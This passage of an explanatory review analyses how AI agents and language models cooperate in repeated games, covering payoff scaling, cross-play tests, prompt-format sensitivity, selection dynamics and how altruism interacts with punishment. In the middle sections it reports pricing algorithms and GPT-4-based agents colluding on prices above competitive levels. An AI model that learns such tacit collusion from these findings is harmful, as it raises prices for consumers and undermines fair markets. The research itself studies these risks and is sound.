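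The prompt described a criminal interrogation and stated the payoffs as penalties to minimise. The original penalties were 0 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers multiplied these by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. At every scale, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation under grim trigger is 0.33 and the lowest α is 0.25. A self-interested player that reasons backwards from the known end should always defect, whatever the scale. Neither mechanism therefore predicts that scaling the penalties affects cooperation.

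In 10,000 games, changing only the scale of the payoffs changed cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, so an average across models would hide much of the effect. A fixed preference for cooperating cannot explain the whole pattern. The gain from defecting on a cooperator ranged from 0.02 to 2,000, so such a preference should make every model cooperate less as the payoffs grow, or not respond at all.

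The effects of instructions also depended on scale. The researchers told each model either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. When no penalty in the prompt exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after being told they were selfish. For Claude and Gemini, this reversed at larger scales. A stable preference does not easily explain that result. The models may instead have interpreted small penalties differently, or misjudged which option was the cooperative one.

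The prompt's language changed how strongly models responded to scale, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the Chinese and Arabic prompts described penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward, which could have confused it. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five language versions as different prompts. They also found that a model's next move generally depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's, which counts against describing these models simply as reciprocators.

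People's cooperation can also vary with the stakes, though Han and colleagues note that the effects are usually modest. Larger stakes are a real change for people, because the money may matter more to them. An evaluator of language models should repeat a test at several payoff scales before attributing a cooperation rate to the model. If the rate varies widely, the evaluator has measured a response to the size of the payoffs as well as any disposition to cooperate.

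### Costs and benefits in small language models

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) changed payoffs in ways that do matter strategically. They tested seven families of small open-weight models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters), so their results may not apply to the much larger models companies now deploy as agents. In each family they compared a model that had only learned to predict text, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds, and the prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round.

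One game was a three-player donation game, in which a cooperator loses c and gives b to each of the other two players. The grim-trigger threshold is c/(2b). If an altruist puts weight α on each partner's payoff, the lowest α at which it cooperates is also c/(2b). The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves when models had access to the last forty rounds.

| Benefit to others per point paid (2b/c) | Lowest δ and lowest α | Text prediction only | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
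|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.42 | 54.3 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 52.9 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| 1.4 | 0.71 | 53.7 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 54.3 | 13.4 | 8.7 |

Both thresholds more than doubled, but cooperation barely changed. This is consistent with self-interested reciprocity, because the stated δ of 0.99 is above the threshold in every row. It is harder to reconcile with altruism, unless few of the models had an α between 0.42 and 0.91. The text-prediction models cooperated about half the time at every payoff, as they would if they chose at random, although their rates in some other games were far from one half.

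Payoffs had a larger effect in the public goods game. When each player's return on a contributed point fell from 0.8 to 0.4, contributions fell from 42 to 31 per cent in the models trained on preferences or rewards and from 43 to 34 per cent in those trained on demonstrations. In the text-prediction models, contributions fell only from 60 to 57 per cent. In the five two-choice games in which all players had the same role, further training lowered cooperation and, on average, made it more sensitive to incentives.

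### Longer histories and announced final rounds

A designer can also change how many past rounds an agent sees. Cooperation fell when Liu and colleagues showed models the last forty rounds instead of the last two, even though a longer record need not make cooperation harder, since tit-for-tat needs only the last round. Across six games, the average fall was about 1 percentage point for the text-prediction models, 8 points for versions trained on demonstrations and 11 points for versions trained further on preferences or rewards. Both of these later versions cooperated less with the longer record in all seven model families.

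Liu and colleagues suggest that agents may withdraw cooperation after a defection, and that their responses then reinforce each other. A longer record could make recovery harder because old defections stay in view. Suppose two agents each cooperate half the time whenever they can see a defection. The chance that two given consecutive rounds contain no defection is 1 in 16, but for forty rounds it is practically zero. A short record would then let the agents start again, much as a limited punishment does.

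A larger context window or better record-keeping can lower cooperation even if the payoffs, the horizon and the model stay the same. Later training doesn't necessarily remove this effect. In the Nemotron-Cascade family, a stage of reinforcement learning on instruction following raised cooperation with both short and long records, but showing more history still reduced cooperation, and by more than it had in the original model.

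To test the effect of the future, the researchers gave models the same past records and changed the instructions for one decision. One version said that the round was the last. The other gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, said that others would see the model's action, and told it to maximise long-run points. These percentages are averages over all three kinds of model:

| Game | Final round | Likely to continue |
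|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| Three-player donation game | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| Shared resource, choosing to take less | 43.9 | 59.0 |

Cooperation that depends on repeated-game incentives should collapse in the final round, as Gemini 3 Pro's did in Affonso's experiment. In the public goods and donation games, cooperation hardly changed in the final round. This is consistent with altruism, but the models responded only weakly to payoffs in the donation game, so habit or a failure to use the instructions is at least as likely. But in the shared-resource game, the prospect of future rounds increased restraint by 25 points in the models trained on preferences or rewards and by 6 points in the text-prediction models.

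In the donation game, the measured level of cooperation also depended on the test. Models cooperated in 61 per cent of these final-round decisions, far more than the trained versions did during 200 rounds of play. In the final-round test, the records were scripted and the models chose an action without first writing a rationale. Either difference could have contributed to the gap.

Another test used records from real public goods games. Under final-round instructions, showing the record reduced contributions by an average of 16 percentage points after training on demonstrations and 12 after training on preferences or rewards. A self-interested player has no reason to respond to the past in a last round, so these reductions look more like a taste for reciprocity or a habit of responding to earlier behaviour. But the 12-point average had a standard deviation of 32 points across families, so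 a developer could not use it to predict a particular model's response.

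## Testing cooperation with new partners, in new settings and under selection

Reciprocity depends on how a partner responds, so an agent that learned it with one partner may fail with a stranger who responds differently. An altruist has a reason to cooperate however the partner responds, but a stranger may exploit the altruist. High cooperation between agents that trained together does not rule out either problem.

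### Running a cross-play test

In a cross-play test, agents meet partners from outside their own training run. A thorough version has five steps:

1. Train several pairs separately, changing only the random seed, and freeze every agent.
2. Measure each agent's payoff with its training partner, both from where training ended and from random starting points.
3. Pair it with agents from the other runs, first in the same environment and then in altered ones.
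4. Pair it with fixed strategies, including a constant defector and an unconditional cooperator.
5. Train a new self-interested agent against the frozen one, to find weaknesses that the fixed strategies miss.

The random starting points control for unfamiliar situations. An agent may do badly with a stranger because the stranger behaves differently, or only because the game has reached a situation that rarely came up late in training. If the agent also does badly with its old partner from a random start, the stranger's behavior is not the whole cause.

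The results fit in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each partner. If D is the average score with training partners and O is the average with other partners, the proportion of the score lost is (D − O)/D.

Suppose one pair has learned grim trigger in the standard matrix and earns 3 each. Another pair has learned an alternating strategy, which cooperates only after both players have defected, and averages 2 each. When an agent from one pair meets an agent from the other, the alternating agent soon defects after a round of mutual cooperation, and the grim-trigger agent then defects forever. From then on the alternating agent cooperates every second round and averages 0.5, while the grim-trigger agent averages 3. On the index that runs from 0 at mutual defection to 1 at mutual cooperation, the average falls by half, from 0.75 in training to 0.375. The grim-trigger agent earns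 as much as it did in training, so an evaluator who looked only at its payoff would miss the failure.

Testing agents against fixed strategies reveals a different weakness, vulnerability to exploitation. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator each earn 30 points with a cooperative partner, but against a constant defector tit-for-tat earns 9 and the unconditional cooperator earns none. Pairing the tested agent with the unconditional cooperator in step 4 shows whether the agent exploits others when it can.

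### Why colluding algorithms failed with new rivals

The pricing algorithms of Eschenbaum and colleagues colluded with their training partners but returned to roughly the one-shot equilibrium with new rivals. Their behaviour in training had looked like sound reciprocity. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other punished it, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

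Dorner (2021) points out in *Algorithmic collusion* that a firm that lowers its price after a rival does may just be competing selfishly, not punishing the rival. Punishment is strong evidence of a strategy to sustain collusion only if it costs the punisher something in the short term. The gradual return to the high price is harder to explain as ordinary competition, because each seller passes up a chance to undercut the other.

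Pairs of sellers also differed widely, which the averages did not show. Each seller chose among 20 prices and saw both sellers' last prices, so there were 400 possible situations. A frozen seller's policy assigns one price to each situation. Two frozen policies therefore determine each new pair of prices from the last, until the sellers settle on fixed prices or repeat a cycle. Some pairs of sellers returned to the collusive price from all 400 situations. Others returned only from some situations and otherwise settled elsewhere.

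When two sellers from different training pairs meet, their strategies together determine how prices move from one period to the next. Eschenbaum and colleagues examined two such matches between sellers that had all charged the same high price in training. Each match could end in several ways, but none of them was a return to that price. The sellers had learned the same cooperative outcome but incompatible ways of getting back to it.

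The researchers also changed the rival's costs. In their market, a change in costs moved the one-shot equilibrium and joint-maximum prices but not the profits at those prices. The collusion index still fell by 72 per cent on average. It fell most when the new rival's costs were the same or nearly the same as the old one's. The index stayed higher when costs differed more, mainly because the seller with lower costs did well, so a higher index did not mean that both sellers were cooperating. After further learning, each seller's profit index recovered to between 0.65 and 0.88.

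A cross-play test should also include agents that move at random. At the lowest cost level in this market, nearly every available price was above the one-shot equilibrium, so two sellers choosing prices at random earned more than the equilibrium profit. Part of a high index at that cost level therefore comes from the list of prices rather than from learning.

### What made the high prices carry over

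Eschenbaum and colleagues then let each algorithm see only its own last price. In markets with higher costs, training still produced high prices, which stayed almost the same with new rivals and from random starting points. In the other markets, the index was not high even in training. The researchers attribute this robustness to the limited information, which forces an algorithm to learn simpler patterns that are less specific to one rival.

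However, an algorithm that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut. Once frozen, it follows the same sequence of prices whatever the rival does, so a rival could learn to undercut it without facing retaliation. These high prices resemble the cooperation without threats that Banchio and Mantegazza found. They are robust to strangers that trained in the same way, but not necessarily to exploiters. Step 5 would test this, but the researchers did not train an exploiter. They did find lower profits when the algorithms kept updating than when they stayed frozen, which is consistent with some of them learning to undercut.

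Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should be concerned about firms coordinating the design of their algorithms, for example by settling on the same limited inputs. Dorner, who reaches a related view for different reasons, doubts that collusion between learning algorithms in simple simulations will carry over to complex markets. He considers centralised pricing algorithms that serve several competitors a more immediate concern.

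Later experiments suggest that agents can become less dependent on one partner through rematching or shared prior training. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched Q-learners within groups, the learners dropped the alternating strategy, which would have failed in the example above. Language models already have much of their training in common. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level without having trained together, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Because these agents were copies of one model, this is weaker evidence of cooperation with new partners than a match between models from different developers would provide.

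### Language models with fixed and changing partners

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, provides such matches. It tests six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers ran each combination three times and told every model to maximise its own points.

The models played four games. Two were a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and a three-player public goods game. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gains 2 and the other loses 2, so each has an incentive to name a number just below its partner's. In the fourth, the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

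Each game had a one-shot version, a version repeated with the same partner, and two versions in which partners changed at random every round. In one of these, players saw their current partner's recent rounds. In the other, they also saw the recent rounds of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. The continuation probability was 0.8, and the records covered three rounds. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

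| Game | One-shot | Same partner | Changing partners, basic record | Changing partners, fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Repeated play with one partner recovered more than half of the possible gain, and changing partners reduced the recovered gain by roughly half or more. In the traveler's dilemma, records of past conduct did not help.

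The averages overstate cooperation because of the trust game, where the average payoff depends only on whether the first player invests. If the first player invests and the second keeps everything, they earn 0 and 20, the same total as the 10 each from mutual cooperation. A high score can therefore include a good deal of exploitation.

Two arrangements that don't rely on future rounds did better. The average was 0.80 when players could agree on binding payments to one another, and 0.70 when they could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan.

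### Why cooperation fell when partners changed

Incentives alone do not explain the fall. In the prisoner's dilemma, the grim-trigger threshold is 0.5 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.67, both below 0.8. Tewolde and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation with changing partners too. The models also did well with changing partners in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator. They averaged 4.96 and 4.89 out of 5, slightly more than the 4.79 they averaged with a fixed partner.

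The proof requires everyone to follow a rule under which each player starts out "good" and becomes "bad" by failing to cooperate in a round when all of its partners were good. Players cooperate with good partners and defect on bad ones, and defecting on a bad partner does not make a player bad. To apply the rule, a player needs the complete history, including who each past partner was and how that partner had behaved. If players have records of only three rounds, cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium, but Tewolde and colleagues do not claim that the punishments remain credible.

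A basic record does not distinguish a defector from a player that punished one. If players treat both as bad, punishing harms the punisher and mistakes spread through the group. The fuller record lowered cooperation further, even though it should solve this problem. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble with the extra information or with the way the prompt described it.

The models also gave one another little incentive to keep a good record. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. The prisoner's dilemma here has the incentives of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. If partners look only at the latest move and δ = 0.8, the earlier condition δ(p − q) > c/b means that cooperating gives a higher expected payoff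 only if it raises the next partner's chance of cooperating by more than 0.625. If half of all partners ignore the record, the increase is at most 0.5, so a self-interested agent should defect even if the other half reciprocate perfectly.

Poor opening moves made this worse. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, the models other than Gemini chose to free-ride or undercut in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds with changing partners, so many players acquired a bad record immediately. In a group, a bad record harms a player's relationship with everyone it meets, rather than with one fixed partner. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58 per cent of decisions with changing partners and did not mention reciprocity as a motive.

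In extra prisoner's dilemma runs with the basic record, the average payoff was higher at δ = 0.7 (1.54) than at δ = 0.9 (1.32), which seems to contradict any explanation based on incentives. The scoring may explain part of the difference. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and weighted later ones by δ, so the first round counted for about 30 per cent of the score at δ = 0.7 and about 10 per cent at δ = 0.9. If the models cooperated most before anyone had a record, a lower δ would raise the score even if their behaviour stayed the same.

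### Unfamiliar groups and situations

Larger tests, such as Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, place agents in groups of strangers. Researchers train a group of agents in a simulated world, stop their learning, and mix them with a background population they have never met. In some scenarios the trained agents are the majority, and in others they join a majority with established habits. The score is the trained agents' average return. It measures how well agents cope with strangers more than how well they cooperate, since an agent can also score well by exploiting a generous background population.

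Concordia applied this approach to language models. Agents describe what they want to do in words, and a program built on a language model works out the consequences. The NeurIPS 2024 Concordia contest scored agents on their ability to achieve mutual gains with unfamiliar partners, in situations ranging from negotiation to collective action. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith and colleagues (2025) reported large gaps between what the entries could do and what reliable cooperation would require, particularly where agents had to persuade others or enforce norms. Reciprocity in a group depends on those skills. An altruist can contribute without them but cannot stop others from taking advantage. The entries used models from 2024, so the contest is weak evidence of how large the gaps are now.

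### Changing only the presentation

Even a change in a prompt's layout can count as a new setting. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of prompts that presented the same information in different formats. Four models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoff matrix, against copies of themselves and against four fixed strategies, with 30 runs per condition. The prompt gave each model the persona of a strategic player that maximises its long-term payoff and studies its opponent for patterns to exploit. This persona was written as prose, as a bulleted list or as a table.

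Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2 per cent of moves with the prose version and 23.0 per cent with the bulleted version. The next table shows the size of the change, in percentage points, when the researchers replaced the prose. For the fixed strategies, the figure is the average of the four changes, ignoring their direction.

| Model | Bullets, two copies | Bullets, fixed strategies | Table, two copies | Table, fixed strategies |
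|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 31.5 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7 | 7.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

Ye and colleagues emphasise that interaction between copies can magnify a small change, because one agent's defection provokes the other's. But it can also hide a large change, as it did when personas were written as a table instead of prose. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated almost equally often in both formats, so an evaluator who tested only copies would have judged the change harmless. Against fixed strategies, the same change moved cooperation by 59 points on average.

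The results are also relevant to the last-round test. Both players knew that the game had ten rounds. If GPT-5.2 had defected in every last round, its cooperation rate could not have exceeded 90 per cent. Its actual rate was 98.2 per cent, so it must have cooperated in at least 82 per cent of last rounds, although the prompt told it to maximise its payoff. An evaluator might have concluded that it had a strong preference for cooperating. Such a preference would be of little use to an operator, whatever its origin, because it mostly disappears when someone adds bullet points.

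Some features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. The three personas differed slightly in wording as well as layout, and the bulleted one ended with an instruction to stay "strategic and competitive". The program recorded a defection when a model twice failed to give a readable answer, so a format that caused more such failures would appear to reduce cooperation. The starting level was also unstable. In a separate comparison that kept the prose persona, describing the game in moral terms raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, so it must have started at 80.7 per cent or less.

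Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers state in advance which changes should and should not affect the result. In these tests, lowering δ should affect incentive-based cooperation, while formatting the persona as a bulleted list should not affect either mechanism. To apply this, an evaluator can repeat each diagnostic test with several equivalent prompts and treat the spread between them as part of the result.

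### Selecting models for payoff

Partners also change because users and developers replace agents that earn little with agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection. They started with equal shares of the six models and, for 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those that earned more against the current mixture. Each step multiplies a model's share by a factor proportional to e raised to 0.1 times its payoff. If one model consistently earns 0.05 more than another, its share relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 150 over the run.

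In one-shot games, selection lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02. GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated there, had the lowest payoff and lost its share to the others. It often gave exploring or staying unpredictable as reasons, so its cooperation may not have been altruistic. But selection acts on behavior, so it would have removed an altruist in the same way.

With repetition, selection raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.99. The improvement was largest where the original mixture had done worst, with scores rising from 0.33 to 0.99 in the public goods game and from 0.36 to 1.00 in the traveler's dilemma. As models that started fights or missed chances to cooperate became rarer, the remaining models met better partners and earned more. The researchers did not calculate the effect for changing partners, because payoffs there depend on the whole group rather than on separate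 matches.

Selection here chose among six existing models without producing new strategies, and none of the six had been trained to exploit the others. The result is good evidence that reciprocity can outcompete clumsy play, but weaker evidence that it can withstand a capable exploiter.

### When selection preserves a cooperative preference

Economists have studied how selection acts on preferences. In their models, agents act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine how fast each preference spreads. Whether a cooperative preference lasts depends largely on whether others can recognise it and on who meets whom.

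In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya modelled a large population of agents who may have any preferences, meet at random and play an equilibrium given those preferences. If agents can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in the standard matrix means mutual cooperation. Suppose everyone defects and earns 1. A few newcomers who recognise one another can earn 3 by cooperating with one another and 1 by defecting against everyone else. They never earn less than the others and sometimes earn more, so they spread.

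If agents cannot observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. A selfish newcomer among cooperators earns 5 while they earn 3, and they cannot treat it differently because they cannot identify it.

Between these extremes, a simple calculation shows how much recognition is enough. Suppose the population cooperates except with partners it recognises as selfish, and it recognises them with probability p. A rare selfish agent earns P when recognised and T otherwise, so it does worse than the cooperators if pP + (1 − p)T < R, or

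p > (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the grim-trigger threshold, with the probability of recognition replacing the probability of another round, and it equals 0.5 in the standard matrix. Recognition protects only preferences that respond to it. An altruist whose fixed α is high enough for mutual cooperation in the standard matrix also cooperates with defectors, so knowing that a partner is selfish does not help it.

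Mutual defection can become unstable if newcomers have even a small chance of recognising each other. If each newcomer recognises another with probability 0.1 and then cooperates, newcomers average 1.29 when paired together, against 1 for everyone else. Dekel and colleagues found more generally that an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when preferences are unobservable may become unstable if there is any chance of observing them. But a recognition probability of 0.1 is far too low to protect a cooperative population from selfish newcomers.

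Artificial agents could recognise each other's preferences from published objectives or by inspecting each other's code. This evidence has to be hard to fake, because selection would favour selfish agents that pass as cooperative by displaying a cooperative objective.

In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull assumed that agents cannot see each other's preferences but may be more likely to meet their own type. Their index of assortativity, σ, is in effect the chance that a rare type meets its own kind, and it is 0 when matching is random. They proved that selection favours the *homo moralis* agents described earlier, with moral weight κ equal to σ, and that preferences leading to different behaviour are not stable. Under random matching, selection therefore favours plain self-interest.

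Mutual cooperation in the standard matrix requires a κ of at least 0.5, so σ must reach 0.5 too. The same threshold follows directly from the payoffs, because a rare defector meets another defector with probability σ and earns σP + (1 − σ)T on average, which is less than R when σ exceeds 0.5. In the donation game the threshold is c/b, which is Hamilton's rule for altruism between relatives. Wang and colleagues' evolved agents fit this pattern, since selection favored selfish rewards when partners met at random, and cooperation flourished when cooperators met one another.

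Developers can set σ unintentionally by how they choose a model. A developer that runs each candidate against copies of itself and keeps the one with the highest payoff is selecting at σ = 1, which favours cooperators. Customers who each pick whichever model earns most in a mixed market are selecting at close to σ = 0, so a cooperative preference that survived the developer's selection may be lost at this stage.

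### Retraining for the agent's own payoff

Retraining can remove a preference without any competitor. If a developer takes an altruistic agent and continues training it on its own payoff alone, the new reward no longer gives it a reason to help a partner who cannot respond. The loss may be hard to see at first. Suppose an agent plays one-shot donation games and a single parameter sets its probability of cooperating, p, through the usual S-shaped logistic curve. Training on its own payoff pushes the parameter down at a rate proportional to

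c × p(1 − p).

When the agent cooperates with probability p = 0.99, the push towards defection is about one twenty-fifth as strong as at p = 0.5, because the agent rarely defects and so rarely discovers the gain from doing so. At a constant learning rate, about 88 per cent of the training needed to reduce cooperation from 99 to 50 per cent is spent on the decline from 99 to 90. A developer who sees 95 per cent cooperation after a short round of retraining should therefore also check whether the rate is falling.

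Reciprocity can survive the same retraining, because it earns the agent more as long as partners respond strongly enough to its moves. But it can erode slowly when everyone cooperates. Nobody then has to punish, so an agent that has lost the ability to punish earns as much as one that still has it. Neither selection nor retraining preserves the ability under these conditions, and the group can become defenceless before any defector arrives. Developers can counter this by keeping some defectors among the partners used for retraining, so that agents that still punish them earn more than those that do not.

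## Using preferences and repeated-game incentives together

An agent can put some weight on its partner's payoff and also expect to lose future cooperation if it defects. In some games, these two reasons together support cooperation better than either alone, but in others altruism makes cooperation harder to sustain because it weakens the threat of punishment.

### When altruism lowers the patience required

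Suppose two agents with the same altruism weight α play the repeated donation game. Each values a round of mutual cooperation at (1 + α)(b − c), defecting on a cooperator at b − αc, and mutual defection at 0. Putting these values into the grim-trigger threshold gives

δ ≥ (c − αb)/(b − αc).

With b = 3 and c = 1, a weight of 0.2 on the partner's payoff lowers the minimum δ for cooperation from 0.33 to 0.14. This is mainly because defecting lowers the partner's payoff by 3, which the agent counts as a loss of 0.6, so its gain from defecting falls from 1 to 0.4. At δ = 0.2, altruism and repetition together are enough to sustain cooperation, though neither is enough alone.

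Altruism also helps agents that doubt their partners. The risk-dominance threshold becomes 2(c − αb)/((1 − α)(b + c)), which falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the same example. Cooperation also survives larger changes in payoffs when altruism and repetition are combined. With b = 3, it lasts until c exceeds 0.6 with altruism of 0.2 alone, 1.5 with repetition at δ = 0.5 alone, and about 1.9 with both.

Each agent has to meet the condition separately. If only one of the two is altruistic, its self-interested partner still needs δ ≥ 0.33 to cooperate, so the partner defects at δ = 0.2.

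In the standard matrix, altruism also changes which punishments are credible. An agent with α above 0.25 prefers to cooperate with a defector, so it would not carry out a threat of permanent mutual defection. At α = 0.5, however, the agents can credibly threaten an outcome in which the offender cooperates while the victim defects. Each agent is then playing its best reply to the other, and the offender values each round at 2.5, compared with 4.5 under mutual cooperation.

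| α | Lowest δ, donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | Lowest δ, standard matrix | Credible punishment in the standard matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Both defect |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | Both defect |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.37 | Both defect |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | Offender cooperates, victim defects |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0 | None needed |

Altruism lowers the required δ throughout the table. But a designer who gave agents an α of 0.5 and expected them to learn grim trigger would be relying on a threat that neither agent wants to carry out.

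### How altruism can weaken punishment

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayal. Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, separates three effects of greater altruism: it reduces the temptation to harm others, makes people less willing to punish, and makes some punishments less severe. A punishment becomes less severe when it benefits someone else. If a fine of 10 goes to other people, a selfish offender loses 10, but an offender with an altruism weight of 0.5 counts the loss as only 5.

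In Povey's model, islanders drink beer in adjoining gardens. One at a time, each finishes a bottle and either walks to the bin or throws the bottle into a neighbour's garden. Throwing it lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1 and raises the thrower's by between 0 and 1, because it saves a walk. To deter littering, the islanders can threaten to throw later bottles at anyone who litters.

Suppose δ is 0.8, all walk lengths are equally likely, and islanders punish only when they would want to throw anyway. The threat of punishment then keeps the island clean up to an altruism weight of about 0.82. At 0.9, an islander is willing to throw only one bottle in ten. The offender also counts the thrower's convenience as a benefit, so each bottle thrown feels like a loss of about 0.15 instead of 1. The temptation to litter is small, but the threat is too weak to deter it. Povey also allows harsher punishments,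 in which islanders who refuse to punish become targets themselves, and still finds that altruism must generally be neither too low nor too high.

In *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, Nakao (2008) shows the same conflict in a repeated game closer to the donation game. Two players each choose how much to give. A gift of size a raises the partner's payoff by a and lowers the giver's by an amount that grows at an increasing rate with a. If either player gives less than agreed, both switch permanently to the gifts they would choose with no threat of punishment.

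Suppose the cost is a⁴, so that a gift of about 0.63 maximises the total payoff. The next table compares selfish players with players whose altruism weight is 0.25, which Nakao writes as a weight of 0.8 on the player's own payoff and 0.2 on its partner's.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gift during punishment | 0 | 0.40 |
| Immediate gain from defecting | 0.157 | 0.060 |
| Loss in each later round | 0.472 | 0.100 |
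| Lowest δ that sustains the best gift | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Altruism reduces the temptation to defect by 62 per cent but the punishment for defecting by 79 per cent, so players have to be more patient to sustain cooperation. If the cost of giving is a² instead, the same altruism lowers the required δ from 0.50 to 0.44.

The result reverses because players can choose how much to give. In the two-action donation game, an agent with α = 0.25 gives nothing during punishment, as a selfish agent would. In Nakao's game, the same agent keeps giving about 0.40 because the cost of giving, a⁴, is tiny for small gifts. Punishment therefore becomes milder even though altruism is too weak to sustain full cooperation by itself. Nakao finds that cooperation can be hardest at intermediate levels of altruism, where players are too kind to punish effectively but still tempted to give less than they should.

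A designer can fix an artificial agent's punishments in advance instead of letting its preferences determine them. Lerer and Peysakhovich, for example, wrote the switching rule for their constructed tit-for-tat by hand. If a fixed rule in the a⁴ example made the agent give nothing to an offender, the offender would still choose to give 0.40 but would receive nothing, and the required δ would fall to about 0.13. Altruism would then help again, because it would reduce the temptation without making the agent less willing to punish.

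### When altruism lowers contributions in a group

Nakao's players punish by giving less. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, study a one-shot public goods game in which members can pay to harm those who contribute too little. Each member's weight on another's payoff has two parts. One is a fixed altruism weight α. The other depends on the other member's contribution, and ranges from −λ for contributing nothing to λ for contributing everything. A member punishes anyone for whom the combined weight is negative, which means anyone who contributes less than

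(λ − α)/(2λ).

More altruism therefore lowers the contribution that a member must make to avoid punishment. For an example, take a group of ten with λ = 0.2. Each member contributes between 0 and 1, every unit contributed gives each member 0.2, and a contribution of e costs the contributor e²/2. In equilibrium, members contribute these amounts:

| α | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.06 | 0.35 |
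| 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |

Up to an altruism level of α = 0.12, members contribute just enough to avoid punishment. At α = 0.12, they contribute only what selfish members would if nobody could punish, and each member's payoff has fallen from about 0.88 to 0.38. Contributions then rise with altruism, but even at α = 0.9 they remain below their level at α = 0. Hwang and Bowles prove that the range of α in which altruism is harmful is wider when reciprocity is stronger.

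Some evidence from people supports the assumption that altruists punish less. Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment with American students in which an increase of one standard deviation in altruism lowered spending on punishment by 0.13 standard deviations, which is a small effect. The conclusion that altruism can reduce contributions also depends on why people punish. In the model, members want to harm low contributors for its own sake. If they punished to change behaviour, more altruism could make them punish more, since they would count the benefits to the rest of the group. Altruism also could not reduce contributions if members rewarded high contributors instead of punishing low ones.

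The Reciprocators described earlier earn extra reward for retaliating, so adding altruism to their objective could cause the problem that Hwang and Bowles describe. Hwang and Bowles suggest, without detailed analysis, that a group might do better if some members were altruistic and others reciprocal than if the same members were both. A designer could try this by giving the two dispositions to different agents.

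### How a few committed cooperators sustain cooperation

Preferences and incentives can also work together when they belong to different agents. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that a small chance of meeting a committed reciprocator can make selfish players cooperate until near a known end. Suppose player 2 thinks there is a probability q that player 1 can only play tit-for-tat. The argument has three steps:

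1. If player 1 is in fact selfish and departs from tit-for-tat, it reveals this. Backward induction then leads both players to defect for the rest of the game.
2. While many rounds remain, losing that cooperation costs more than one defection earns. A selfish player 1 therefore plays tit-for-tat as well.
3. Player 2 cannot tell the two kinds of player apart and faces tit-for-tat either way, so it cooperates until near the end.

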